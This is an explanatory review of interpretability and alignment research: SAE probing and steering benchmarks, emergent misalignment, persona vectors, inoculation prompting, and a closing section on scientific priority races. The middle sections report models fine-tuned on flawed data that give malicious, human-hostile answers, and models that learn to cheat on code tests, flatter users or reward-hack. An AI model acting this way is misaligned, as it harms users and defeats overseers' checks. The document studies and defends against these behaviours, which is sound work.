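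Anthropic had reported in October 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones on a biology task. Its SAE probes took each feature's highest value over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, the share of tasks on which SAEs won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the baselines in that comparison used only the last token. After they added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. They also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, and found no statistically significant improvement in probing from older designs to newer ones.

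At DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues studied one task of practical importance, detecting harmful user requests. They trained probes on about 4,000 prompts, some containing jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's safety training), and tested them on new datasets with different jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of over 0.999 even on the new data. A probe that used one SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, where the team had expected SAEs to have the advantage.

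Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had discarded some of the relevant information.

Smith and colleagues weren't sure that even a perfect SAE should have beaten the simple baseline, because harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. They thought their results were discouraging, but that they justified a change of direction only when combined with the work of Wu's and Kantamneni's teams and an earlier failure to remove dangerous knowledge from a model with SAEs. The group announced that it was giving lower priority to basic research on SAEs, and suggested that the field had invested too much in them.

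### Insiders and outsiders

| Work | Where | SAEs tested | Links to the other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | EleutherAI | their own | correspondence with DeepMind about Gemma Scope |
| Wu and colleagues | mainly Stanford | Gemma Scope | advice from Neel Nanda of DeepMind |
| Heap and colleagues | Bristol | their own | built on code by Belrose and Paulo |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | mainly MIT | Gemma Scope and Llama Scope | Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan are authors |
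| Smith and colleagues | DeepMind | Gemma Scope and retrained versions | Nanda and Rajamanoharan are authors |

The three January papers share no authors and are about different questions. The two probing studies are much more closely related. Nanda was the senior author of one and also worked on the other, so DeepMind's description of them as parallel doesn't mean they were independent. Three of the five works tested Gemma Scope, so a peculiarity of that collection could have affected all three. Kantamneni and colleagues partly ruled this out by repeating their main experiments on Llama 3.1 with another group's SAEs.

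Shared materials partly explain the timing. DeepMind had released the Gemma Scope SAEs in 2024, and testing an SAE on a hundred tasks is much easier when someone else has already trained and labelled it. Many researchers were also worried by then because two years of better reconstruction had produced few practical uses.

Most of the critics had built SAEs. Rajamanoharan and Nanda had helped design the gated and JumpReLU versions, and Belrose and Paulo had written widely used software for training and describing SAEs. In their post *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, Kantamneni and Engels recalled several promising results that disappeared once they found a strong baseline, and added that "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Bias against SAEs is therefore unlikely to explain these groups' findings. The Stanford team had a competing method in its own benchmark, but reported that prompting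 outperformed it.

### Discovery or detection?

The most common defence of SAEs was that these tests measured them on the wrong task. To train a probe, a researcher must already know the concept and have labelled examples of it, and the probe is then trained to detect that concept. An SAE is trained without a chosen concept, which puts it at a disadvantage in these tests but makes it useful to researchers who don't know what to look for. One reader of the post by Kantamneni and Engels argued that even an ideal SAE, with every feature correct, might do worse than the baselines but would be extremely valuable for understanding how a model computes its answers. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Peng and others that has this defence as its title: *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*.

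The probing studies offer some support for this view. In DeepMind's data, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team doubted that it would have noticed this without the feature. It then corrected the data, which probably helped the linear probes as well. In a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that identified ungrammatical sentences mislabelled as grammatical better than their ordinary probe did.

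But they could find the same kinds of fault without an SAE, by looking at the examples behind an ordinary probe's most confident predictions. They conceded that the SAE had made the work much easier, partly because Neuronpedia already had descriptions of its features. This is a real advantage, but a smaller one than finding something no other method could. The defence is also harder to test than the claim it replaces, because nobody can count the unknown concepts that a method has missed.

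### The 2026 reply on steering

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argued that AxBench had underrated SAEs by relying on poor labels. They labelled features with the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users give their own questions on eleven Stack Exchange forums, rather than with descriptions from a language model. They looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and rarely on others, kept the 50 best matches that passed their other checks, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature.

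On several forums, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA had on AxBench. On the larger Gemma model, LoRA had scored about 0.6 and SAEs below 0.2. Prompting still scored higher, so the claim in the paper's subtitle that SAEs can outperform simple baselines is true of some baselines but not of prompting, the simplest one.

The comparison is uneven because AxBench sampled its concepts from a long list of labels, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that best matched a tag, and one of their checks estimated how well a feature would steer. Removing that check made only a modest difference, which suggests that much of their success came from accurate labels. They showed that some SAE features steer well when properly labelled, but their experiment doesn't show how often an SAE has a good feature for the concept a user wants. They described feature steering as "controlled damage"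 to a model, better suited to research than to everyday use.

### SAEs and steering in late 2026

Later work has mostly strengthened the case against treating an SAE's features as the model's own. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features, the kind of test on which Conjecture's SAEs had succeeded almost completely in 2022. Three of four current designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, though they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. The subtitle of *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (October 2026) makes a related point about repeated training: "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

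Groups of features might still be reproducible where single features aren't. For example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while another learns (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (⅔, −⅓, ⅔) and (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔). No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other. The two SAEs therefore share no features by Paulo and Belrose's threshold, yet both sets span the same three-dimensional space. If this is common in real dictionaries, researchers could rely on the space rather than on individual directions, but they would lose the simple labels that made SAEs attractive.

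Researchers still use SAEs to explore models and data. In a September 2026 survey, Shi and colleagues conclude that the recovered features are useful for detection and intervention in particular settings, but warn that a network does not necessarily use a feature just because people can describe it well. Few researchers now present SAEs as a way to list all of a model's features.

Steering has improved more clearly, but by giving up the fixed vector. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a small network v to move an activation h towards a concept in N steps:

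h_{k+1} = h_k + (T/N) · v(h_k, kT/N, c)

Here c describes the concept in words and T sets the strength. If v always returned the same vector δ, the steps would add up to Tδ, which is ordinary activation steering. In their method, called FLAS, v depends on the current activation and the surrounding tokens, so the path can curve and differ between tokens. The language model doesn't change.

FLAS scored 1.015 with the smaller Gemma model on AxBench concepts it had not seen in training, compared with 0.762 for prompting. With the larger model, FLAS scored 1.113 and prompting scored 1.091. Jin and colleagues describe FLAS as the first learned steering method to beat prompting consistently on the benchmark. Its lead is large with the smaller model, but the lead of 0.022 with the larger one could easily be noise, since the confidence interval for the smaller model extends about 0.05 either side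 of its score.

FLAS is also much more complex than the methods of 2023. Activation Addition needed only two prompts and a subtraction, while FLAS trains 98 million parameters for the smaller model and 255 million for the larger one, using examples of 16,000 concepts. It overtook prompting only when the number of training concepts reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. Taking one step instead of three lowered its score on the smaller model to 0.837, still above prompting, so the curved path accounts for only part of the gain. GPT-4o-mini produced the training examples and also graded the results, which may favour methods trained on those examples, although LoRA had the same advantage in 2025 and still scored below prompting.

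## June to November 2025: emergent misalignment and inoculation prompting

In February 2025, while several groups were finding that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lost to simple baselines, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. When asked about unrelated subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes gave malicious answers, including ones hostile to humans. They called this emergent misalignment. By the summer, several groups had linked the behaviour to directions in models' activations. On the same day in October, two teams published the same method for preventing it, which both called inoculation prompting.

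### The original experiment

Betley's team also trained models on two control datasets, and neither made the model misaligned. One contained secure code. The other contained insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Insecure code alone therefore doesn't cause the effect. It seems to matter whether the user is betrayed, as when somebody asks for ordinary code and gets code with a hidden flaw.

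Emergent misalignment also differs from an ordinary jailbreak. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that an affected model can still refuse a directly harmful request while giving misaligned answers to open-ended questions.

The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the model, the questions and the grader. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used 44 of Betley's questions but a stricter grader. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people or promoted something illegal or unethical, but not if the model merely wished for more power. The paper also describes a concurrent study by Edward Turner and others (not the Turner who developed ActAdd), which kept Betley's graders, so the two studies' rates can't be compared directly. In Turner's study, models with as few as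 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, while 99% of their answers were coherent.

Wang's team at OpenAI found that the effect wasn't limited to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. One model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Versions of GPT-4o without any safety training became misaligned too.

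The effect also appeared in reinforcement learning, where a model writes its own answers and training makes high-scoring ones more likely. Rewarding bad advice was enough to cause broad misalignment, even though a grader's score carries far less information than a full written answer. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

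### Three searches for a direction

Soligo and colleagues worked with a small open model like those in Edward Turner's study. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo's team subtracted the average activation for aligned answers from the average for misaligned ones, the same operation several teams had used for steering in 2023. Adding the resulting vector to an aligned model made it misaligned. Removing that direction from several models that had become misaligned in different ways made them more aligned. Soligo's team used the same method to find separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment.

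Edward Turner's study offers a reason to expect that one direction could be enough. It produced emergent misalignment with a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix W. Such an adapter leaves W as it is and changes its output from Wx to

Wx + (a·x)b

where a and b are two lists of numbers that training adjusts. Whatever the input x, the adapter can only add a multiple of the fixed vector b. If a·x is 2 for one token and 0.5 for another, it adds 2b and 0.5b. That is activation steering with a strength that varies from token to token.

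OpenAI's team used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on part of the general text from which GPT-4o had first learned. They searched it as follows:

1. Run GPT-4o on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning, and convert both sets of activations into SAE features.
2. Rank the features by how much their average activity rose.
3. Steer the original model with each of the top 1,000, and keep the ten that produce the most misalignment while no more than 10% of answers become incoherent.
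4. Subtract these features from the fine-tuned models, and check that misalignment falls.

Wang and colleagues called the strongest of the ten the "toxic persona" feature. It was most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several of the others responded to sarcasm. They proposed that a model learns many personas from its first training text, and that fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens the personas likely to give them. Those personas also behave badly in other ways, so the model does too. Some of the reasoning models they trained on bad advice mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

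The third piece of work, *Persona Vectors*, by Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi, Henry Sleight, Owain Evans and Jack Lindsey, came out in July. It used steering vectors for character traits. One of its techniques, preventative steering, adds the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning and leaves it out when the model is in use.

A simple case shows why this counterintuitive method can work. Suppose fitting the training answers requires an activation of 3 along the direction for some bad trait, and the model currently produces 0. Ordinary training would move the model's activation towards 3. If the researchers add a vector that supplies the 3, the model already fits the data, so training leaves its own activation at 0, where it remains after they remove the vector.

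### What the agreement supports

Soligo's team and OpenAI's used different models and found their vectors in different ways, but both could increase or reduce misalignment by steering. The result is therefore unlikely to come from a peculiarity of SAEs or of GPT-4o. A plain difference of averages also worked, which weakens the case that an SAE was necessary. Wang and colleagues said that SAEs had let them make progress faster than simpler methods, and the SAE gave them readable clues, such as the link with sarcasm. But they acknowledged that this was an easy case, because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for and could grade it automatically.

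The two results don't establish that all misaligned models share one direction. Activations from GPT-4o and from a small open model belong to different spaces, so researchers can't directly measure the angle between the two vectors. OpenAI's ten features were related but had different effects. Steering with the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did produce errors. Models trained on different kinds of bad advice misbehaved in different ways, and no single feature reproduced any of these models' behaviour.

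Wang and colleagues also reported that the rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the aligned models from the misaligned ones they examined. This is partly circular, because they had ranked features by their average rise in nine of the misaligned models. The models trained on subtler errors are a fairer test, since they weren't used in the ranking. The feature also rose when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the team's questions first detected misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

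The research groups were connected. All of them built on Betley's work, and Evans, a co-author of the original finding, was also an author of *Persona Vectors*. Wang and colleagues thanked both Evans and Lindsey for feedback. They described the studies by Soligo and Edward Turner as concurrent work that corroborated their own findings, but they also cited Soligo's result in support of the hypothesis behind their search. The teams probably ran their experiments separately, but they may have influenced each other's interpretations.

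Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) later tested the explanation on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, comparing SAE features before and after fine-tuning. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation became stronger, while features for safety and for the model's identity as an assistant became weaker. Steering with single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models almost back to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

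A vector taken from an already misaligned model could be a by-product of the misalignment rather than its cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) therefore extracts its directions before any misaligned model exists. It also compares them with random directions, because removing anything from a model's activations may disturb its behaviour. For example, if removing ten persona directions cuts misaligned answers from 40% to 10%, but removing ten random ones cuts them to 12%, almost none of the drop is specific to the persona directions.

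*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a rival to the persona explanation. It suggests that fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to keep different characters apart, instead of just moving the assistant towards a harmful one. One proposed test is to fine-tune a model on harmful data while also training it to keep answering questionnaires in character as it did before. If the assistant still became harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, collapse would not be necessary for emergent misalignment.

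Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that some questions draw out far more misalignment than others, and that a model's activations on a question before fine-tuning partly predict how misaligned its answers will be afterwards. A direction shared by many models could explain this variation only if the model's response to the direction also depends on the question.

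### Asking for the bad behaviour

The October papers took the idea of preventative steering but used words instead of vectors. They were Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*. Both teams started with training data in which each prompt x has an answer y that shows some unwanted behaviour. They left the answers alone and added an instruction to the prompt that asked for the behaviour, which gives a new prompt x′. Training then minimises

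L = −log p(y | x′)

and in use the model gets ordinary prompts without the instruction.

A choice between two languages illustrates the proposed mechanism. Suppose a model can answer in Spanish or English, and every training answer is in Spanish. If the model gives Spanish probability p, training raises the score for Spanish in proportion to 1 − p. With no instruction, p might be 0.01, so 1 − p is 0.99. An instruction to speak Spanish might raise p to 0.95, which reduces 1 − p to 0.05. With the instruction, the model already tends to answer in Spanish, so training does little to make it speak Spanish in general.

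| | Tan and colleagues | Wichers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Place of the instruction | system prompt | user's message |
| Models | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Qwen2.5 | Qwen 2, Qwen2.5, Mixtral, Llama 3, Gemma |
| Unwanted behaviour | emergent misalignment, backdoors, a language or writing style | cheating on code tests, flattery, a misleading cue, toxic replies |
| What the model should still learn | the other trait in the data, or the narrow task | correct code, sentiment, mathematics, persuasion |

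In one experiment, Tan's team trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, half of them in Spanish and half in French. On other questions, the model then replied in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When the team put "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French. Similarly, an instruction to speak French before the French half only made it answer in Spanish. But because the instruction appeared in only one half of the data, the model could have learned to use one language when it saw that sentence and the other when it didn't. An irrelevant sentence might have had the same effect.

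A second experiment avoided this problem and showed that the meaning of the instruction mattered. Every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and every prompt in a training run had the same instruction. After training with an instruction to speak Spanish, GPT-4.1 replied in English and often still used capitals, although less reliably than after training without the instruction. After training with an instruction to use capitals, it replied in Spanish without capitals.

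For emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues used the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". It greatly reduced the broad misalignment caused by training on each of three datasets: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and a harmless set in which the assistant expressed unusual tastes in art and music. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. A prompt very similar to an effective one, but with no mention of faulty code, didn't help.

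Tan and colleagues also tested whether an instruction works through associations the model has learned. They first taught a Qwen model that an assistant named Bob speaks Spanish and one named Alice writes in capitals. The prompt "You are Bob" then worked about as well for inoculation as a direct instruction to speak Spanish. "You are Alice" had a much weaker effect, and the team didn't know why.

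Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen 2 on programming problems with fake solutions. If the prompt contained a test in which 2 and 3 should give 5, for instance, a fake solution would return 5 for any input. They judged a model's solutions by the test in the prompt and two hidden ones. Even when every training example was fake, the model produced more correct solutions after training with two of the four inoculation prompts than it had before training. It had probably learned from the fakes how to follow instructions and write valid code. Four irrelevant instructions, such as one forbidding C#, did much worse.

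They also tested whether prompts that draw out more bad behaviour before training protect better against it. The correlation was 0.90 for the misleading cue, 0.69 for toxic replies, and 0.57 for both flattery and cheating by Mixtral. A correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation between prompts. They included neutral and irrelevant prompts, which may have raised the correlations because such prompts should neither draw out the behaviour nor protect against it.

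One result does not fit the shared explanation well. None of the prompts made the original Qwen 2 cheat, yet some protected it. In their summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Wichers and colleagues presumed that the prompts failed to make the model cheat because it had not been trained to follow instructions, but this does not explain why some prompts still worked as inoculation.

The method also has practical limits. Developers have to know which behaviour they want to prevent, and small changes in wording can matter. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". Longer training seemed to weaken the protection in some settings, and two of the six models Wichers and colleagues tested became more likely to misbehave when asked.

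### One name and one release date

Both teams took their central idea from Betley's educational control, in which the user asks for insecure code and the model trained on it stays aligned. This was effectively inoculation prompting, though it didn't yet have that name. Tan and colleagues presented their method as an explanation of that result, and Wichers and colleagues credited Betley's team with demonstrating the effect. Tan and his co-author Niels Warncke had also worked on Betley's paper.

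The October papers have no authors in common and each team released its own code, but the teams were in contact before publication. Tan and colleagues thanked Samuel Marks of Anthropic, an author of the other paper, for feedback. Wichers and colleagues state that Tan suggested the name when they discovered that the teams were testing the same idea. By then it was too late for a merger to make sense, so the teams agreed on a common name and release date. A forum post, *Inoculation prompting*, listed under both Tan and Wichers, announced the two papers on the day they came out.

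The teams coordinated only after both projects were well under way, so their matching release dates are not evidence that either depended on the other. Neither team had to rush to be first. Readers also got two sets of experiments, with different models and different unwanted behaviours, under one name, whereas the earlier work on activation engineering and representation engineering used two. The agreement between the teams' results is good evidence that the effect occurs in many settings, but weaker evidence for the mechanism, because both teams tested similar predictions from the same explanation.

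Tan and colleagues checked that their models learned the narrow task and kept their general abilities, although Wichers and colleagues thought that only their own paper measured whether a model could still learn new capabilities. Tan's narrow tasks were things like writing insecure code. Wichers's tests are closer to what a developer would want, since the model had to learn something useful from flawed data.

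### From fixed examples to reinforcement learning

Neither October paper tested the method in reinforcement learning, but Azarbal and others did so that month and called their version recontextualization. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model answers a prompt, and training strengthens or weakens that answer as a response to the same prompt. In recontextualization, training treats the answer as a response to a different prompt, one that asks for the unwanted behaviour. If the model cheats and gets a high score, it learns to cheat when asked and is under less pressure to cheat otherwise.

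Tan and colleagues report that recontextualization reduced specification gaming, where a model follows a task's literal instructions but doesn't fulfill its purpose. The recontextualization paper was concurrent work but not an independent third discovery, since Azarbal, Victor Gillioz and Nevan Wichers co-wrote both it and Wichers's paper. The last author of the recontextualization paper was Alexander Turner, who had helped develop ActAdd in 2023.

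In November 2025 Anthropic reported on training closer to the kind it uses for its products. Its researchers told models about ways of cheating, either in the prompt or through invented documents added to earlier training, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the cheats worked. The models learned to cheat and became misaligned on unrelated tests. The forum post *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* states that inoculation stopped the behaviour from spreading. This second-hand account loosely describes the method as telling the model that the bad data is bad. That would be close to the opposite of the October method, in which the model is told to behave badly, so the post is an unreliable source for what Anthropic did.

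Outsiders couldn't repeat the study exactly because they lacked Claude's weights and the details of Anthropic's training. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. All four learned to cheat in most runs when the prompt described the cheats. Both Olmo models also learned to cheat from documents alone, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

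Misalignment was much less consistent. The highest overall score from documents alone was 12.8%, for the smaller Olmo model. The published figures match a simple average over six tests. The model was misaligned 65% of the time on one test, Frame Colleague, and an average of 2.4% of the time on the other five. When the team accidentally combined documents and prompts, the larger GPT-OSS model became less misaligned than before. Golechha and colleagues also found that the documents made two of the four models more misaligned without any reinforcement learning, which Anthropic had not seen. Learning to cheat can therefore lead to broader misalignment in experiments outside Anthropic, but it doesn't do so reliably, and the reason for the difference is unknown.

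### Inoculation or just a different prompt?

Inoculation always changes the prompt between training and use. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* examines whether that change alone could make an unwanted behaviour disappear. A model may learn to behave in a certain way only when it sees a phrase from its training prompts, even if the phrase is irrelevant. The post's term for this is conditionalization.

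Researchers need an irrelevant prompt for comparison to separate the two effects. Suppose a model shows a bad trait in 80% of answers after ordinary training, 50% after training with an irrelevant sentence and 10% after inoculation. If the effects add up, 30 percentage points of the 70-point fall come from the changed prompt and the other 40 from inoculation.

The post repeats and extends seven experiments from the two October papers, using somewhat different models and tests. Irrelevant prompts often suppressed both good and bad traits, though in the experiment with Spanish and capital letters they made both traits generalise better. With insecure code, training under Qwen's default system prompt and testing under another standard system prompt was enough to reduce emergent misalignment. "Evil assistant" prompts failed in that setting. A prompt that asked directly for insecure code worked,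 but it may have stopped the model from learning anything, since the model could already produce what the data required.

Rewording the inoculation prompt thousands of times, so that the model couldn't rely on one phrase, usually restored the useful trait, but in most experiments it also restored much of the unwanted one. The post concludes that conditionalization explains part of the published effect in at least some cases, but it can't determine how much.

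This is a serious criticism of comparisons with ordinary training, but it doesn't explain all the results. Both teams had tried irrelevant prompts and found them much less effective. The repeat experiments also have weaknesses, including that each result comes from a single training run. Two of them had further problems. For instance, before any training, Qwen 2 scored about 0.32 for persuasiveness in the post's experiment but about 0.08 in Wichers's, probably because the prompts differed slightly.

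Conditionalization also helps explain why inoculated behaviour can return. Tan and colleagues found that some system prompts still elicited broad misalignment from their inoculated models, including one that only described the code the model writes. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt is more likely to bring back suppressed behaviour if it produces activations similar to those from the inoculated training prompts. Activation similarity predicted this better than similarity in wording or meaning. The result is a correlation, based on two sizes of Qwen2.5 and two behaviours, but it suggests that developers can't find all the risky prompts by searching for phrases that resemble the original instruction.

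Inoculation may therefore work best alongside other safeguards. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* combines it with a method that selects a model's first training text to encourage good behaviour. In models with 6.9 billion parameters, neither method measurably interfered with the other.

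## Did competition hurry or spoil the work?

When two sparse autoencoder (SAE) papers came out within nineteen days of each other in 2023, one reader took it as a sign that teams were racing for easy results. "Racing" can mean several things. A team may cut its checks short to publish first. It may withhold a result until its paper is finished, so that nobody else can build on it sooner. Or a company may time its announcements and withhold details because it competes with another company for customers and staff.

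Each of these would leave different evidence. Teams that hurried would have spent less time on a project than on similar projects without a rival, and made mistakes that a few more weeks would have caught. Detecting withholding would require knowing when a team first had its result, which code histories or internal notes could show, and when it first told anyone. Commercial rivalry could show in company correspondence, in announcements that follow a competitor's more closely than chance would explain, or in papers that leave out what a competitor could use.

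For the interpretability and alignment cases, we have publication dates and acknowledgements but hardly any other evidence. The best measurements of how competition affects research come from structural biology.

### What second place costs

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a shared database, the Protein Data Bank, which usually keeps a new structure hidden for two to six months, until the paper comes out. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this delay to find races, in which separate teams deposited the same structure before any of them could see a competitor's. They found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

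Both teams in such a race had finished their work, so comparing what happened to them afterwards shows the effect of coming second. The order was very hard to predict from the teams' experience or reputation, but it wasn't random, so Hill and Stein adjusted for the differences they could observe.

The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, or 44% of the pair's total. It was nearly 20% less likely to appear in one of the top ten journals, which explains most of the citation gap, as the gap fell to 4% between papers in the same journal. Losing also had some effect on careers. Scientists on losing teams received 20% fewer citations to their later work, and novices received 34% fewer.

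These penalties are real but far from winner-take-all. Hill and Stein also surveyed 822 structural biologists, who expected much worse.

| | What scientists expected | What the database showed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first, between submission and publication | 27% | 3% |
| Chance of still publishing after losing | 67% | 85% |
| Citations lost relative to the winner | 59% | 21% |

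"They think that the costs are catastrophic when they're probably not," Hill told Kellogg Insight (2025).

These beliefs matter because they could make a team hurry when it has no good reason to. Suppose a paper would be worth 80 if its authors published now, and 90 if they spent some more months checking it. If p is the chance that a rival publishes in the meantime, and s is the share of the paper's value lost by coming second, waiting is worth on average

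90 × (1 − p·s)

Waiting is worth about 76 with the expected figures (p = 0.27, s = 0.59), so the team should publish now, but about 89 with the measured figures (p = 0.03, s = 0.21), so it should wait. Both values of p cover only the period after submission, and a team that is still running experiments faces a larger risk. Still, the example shows how an exaggerated fear can change the decision.

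### Faster and worse

In a second study, *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein tested whether scientists make this trade. They reasoned that the most important questions attract the most teams and so carry the highest risk of losing the race. They therefore predicted that scientists would solve the structures of the most promising proteins fastest and least well.

They measured a protein's promise by predicting its citations from facts that scientists could have known in advance, such as the organism it came from and how many papers had already been written about it. They measured quality with standard scores of how good the data are and how well the finished structure fits them. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of promise with structures at the 10th. The more promising structures were over 60% more likely to be in a race, were finished about two and a half months sooner,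 and scored about 0.7 standard deviations lower on quality.

Promising proteins may simply be harder to solve. Adjusting for protein size, which predicts difficulty, reduced the effect on quality by only about a tenth. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein studied the structural genomics consortia, publicly funded groups whose task was to fill gaps in the database. These groups published papers on only 19% of their structures, versus 83% for other scientists, so they had less to gain from being first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall as steeply with promise in the consortia's work as in other scientists' work.

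Quality fell less steeply with a protein's promise for the consortia than for other scientists. The consortia also spent longer on promising proteins than on others. These differences suggest that competition led other scientists to finish promising structures over four months faster, with quality 0.4 standard deviations lower. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a conservative estimate, because the consortia may have felt some competition too.

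Comparing structures that turned out to be in a race with the rest would have missed this effect. The raced structures took about five months less, but their quality was practically the same. Hill and Stein argue that scientists respond to the rivals they expect, and an actual race is only a rough guide to those expectations. When they compared human proteins, which attract more competition, with proteins from other organisms, they estimated that the extra competition lowered quality by about 0.2 standard deviations. Studies of simultaneous discoveries could miss similar effects, because a team may rush to beat a rival who never appears or take its time because it doesn't know it has one.

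In one experiment, 309 structural biologists imagined working on a project. Those who read that another team was probably doing the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those who read that this was unlikely. They also planned slightly fewer checks, scoring 3.4% lower on an index that included repeating key experiments and reviewing code. Results were mostly similar in a wider survey, which collected more than 8,000 answers across fields such as ecology, optics and social psychology but didn't cover computer science.

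Later teams eventually made up most of the lost quality by solving the same protein structures again. This repeated work is expensive because improving a structure usually takes an entirely new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that it has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

They expect similar results in fields where scientists agree on which projects are promising, where they lose a lot by finishing second, and where extra time improves the work. Interpretability meets the first condition for some problems. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* publicly described the task that both SAE teams later took up. Nobody has measured how much interpretability researchers lose by finishing second. Extra time can improve an SAE study because the team can train on more data or test more baselines. But a hurried SAE result is also much easier to correct than a hurried protein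 structure. Neel Nanda, for example, repeated Anthropic's main SAE experiment on a single graphics processor.

### Smaller samples

Haste can also make results less reliable by leading scientists to collect less evidence. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated a population of scientists who differed in how large a sample they collected before publishing. A larger sample made a study more likely to detect a real effect but took longer to collect, so a competitor was more likely to publish first. Each new generation of scientists tended to copy the strategies that had been rewarded most. Over many generations, rewarding priority led to smaller samples, and stronger competition made them smaller still.

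*What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, a commentary by one of the model's authors, explains the model's other results. Sample sizes grew when the simulated journals offered "scoop protection", meaning that they also accepted findings identical to ones already published, a policy that the journals of PLOS and eLife had introduced. Larger rewards for negative results made samples smaller. A small study often fails to detect an effect that exists, so when any negative result is well rewarded, running many small studies becomes a good strategy.

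Samples also grew when every study took longer to set up, for example because its plan had to be registered. Suppose each participant takes one day to test and starting a study takes ten days. A study with 20 participants then takes 30 days and one with 80 takes 90, so a scientist can complete three small studies in the time of one large one. If starting takes 60 days, the studies take 80 and 140 days, and the large one takes only 1.75 times as long. Lab Manager's *How to foster innovation in science* reports that scoop protection works in the model but isn't a full solution. The time advantage of small studies explains why, since many of them can still bring more reward than a few large ones.

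A simulation's results follow from its assumptions, and one reviewer called the main results a bit inevitable for that reason. But people behaved similarly in an experiment, *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019). Players uncovered coloured tiles on a grid and guessed the majority colour. Some also competed against another player to be first to answer correctly. According to Tiokhin's thesis, which describes the study of 260 participants, competing players uncovered 3.7 fewer tiles before guessing and were right 7 percentage points less often. When players had to solve an arithmetic problem to uncover each tile, competition reduced the number of tiles uncovered by 3.1 and accuracy by the same 7 points. The task is much simpler than research, but the researchers controlled who competed, which isn't possible with real discoveries.

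### The case for rewarding priority

Rewards for priority also have benefits. They encourage scientists to work hard on difficult problems and to publish soon, so that others can build on the results. They may also spread scientists more efficiently over different problems, since a crowded problem offers each team a smaller chance of winning. Respondents to the survey *The culture of scientific research* thought that competition could bring out the best in people, but 29% of those who commented on its effects mentioned problems such as rushing, less rigorous methods and cutting corners.

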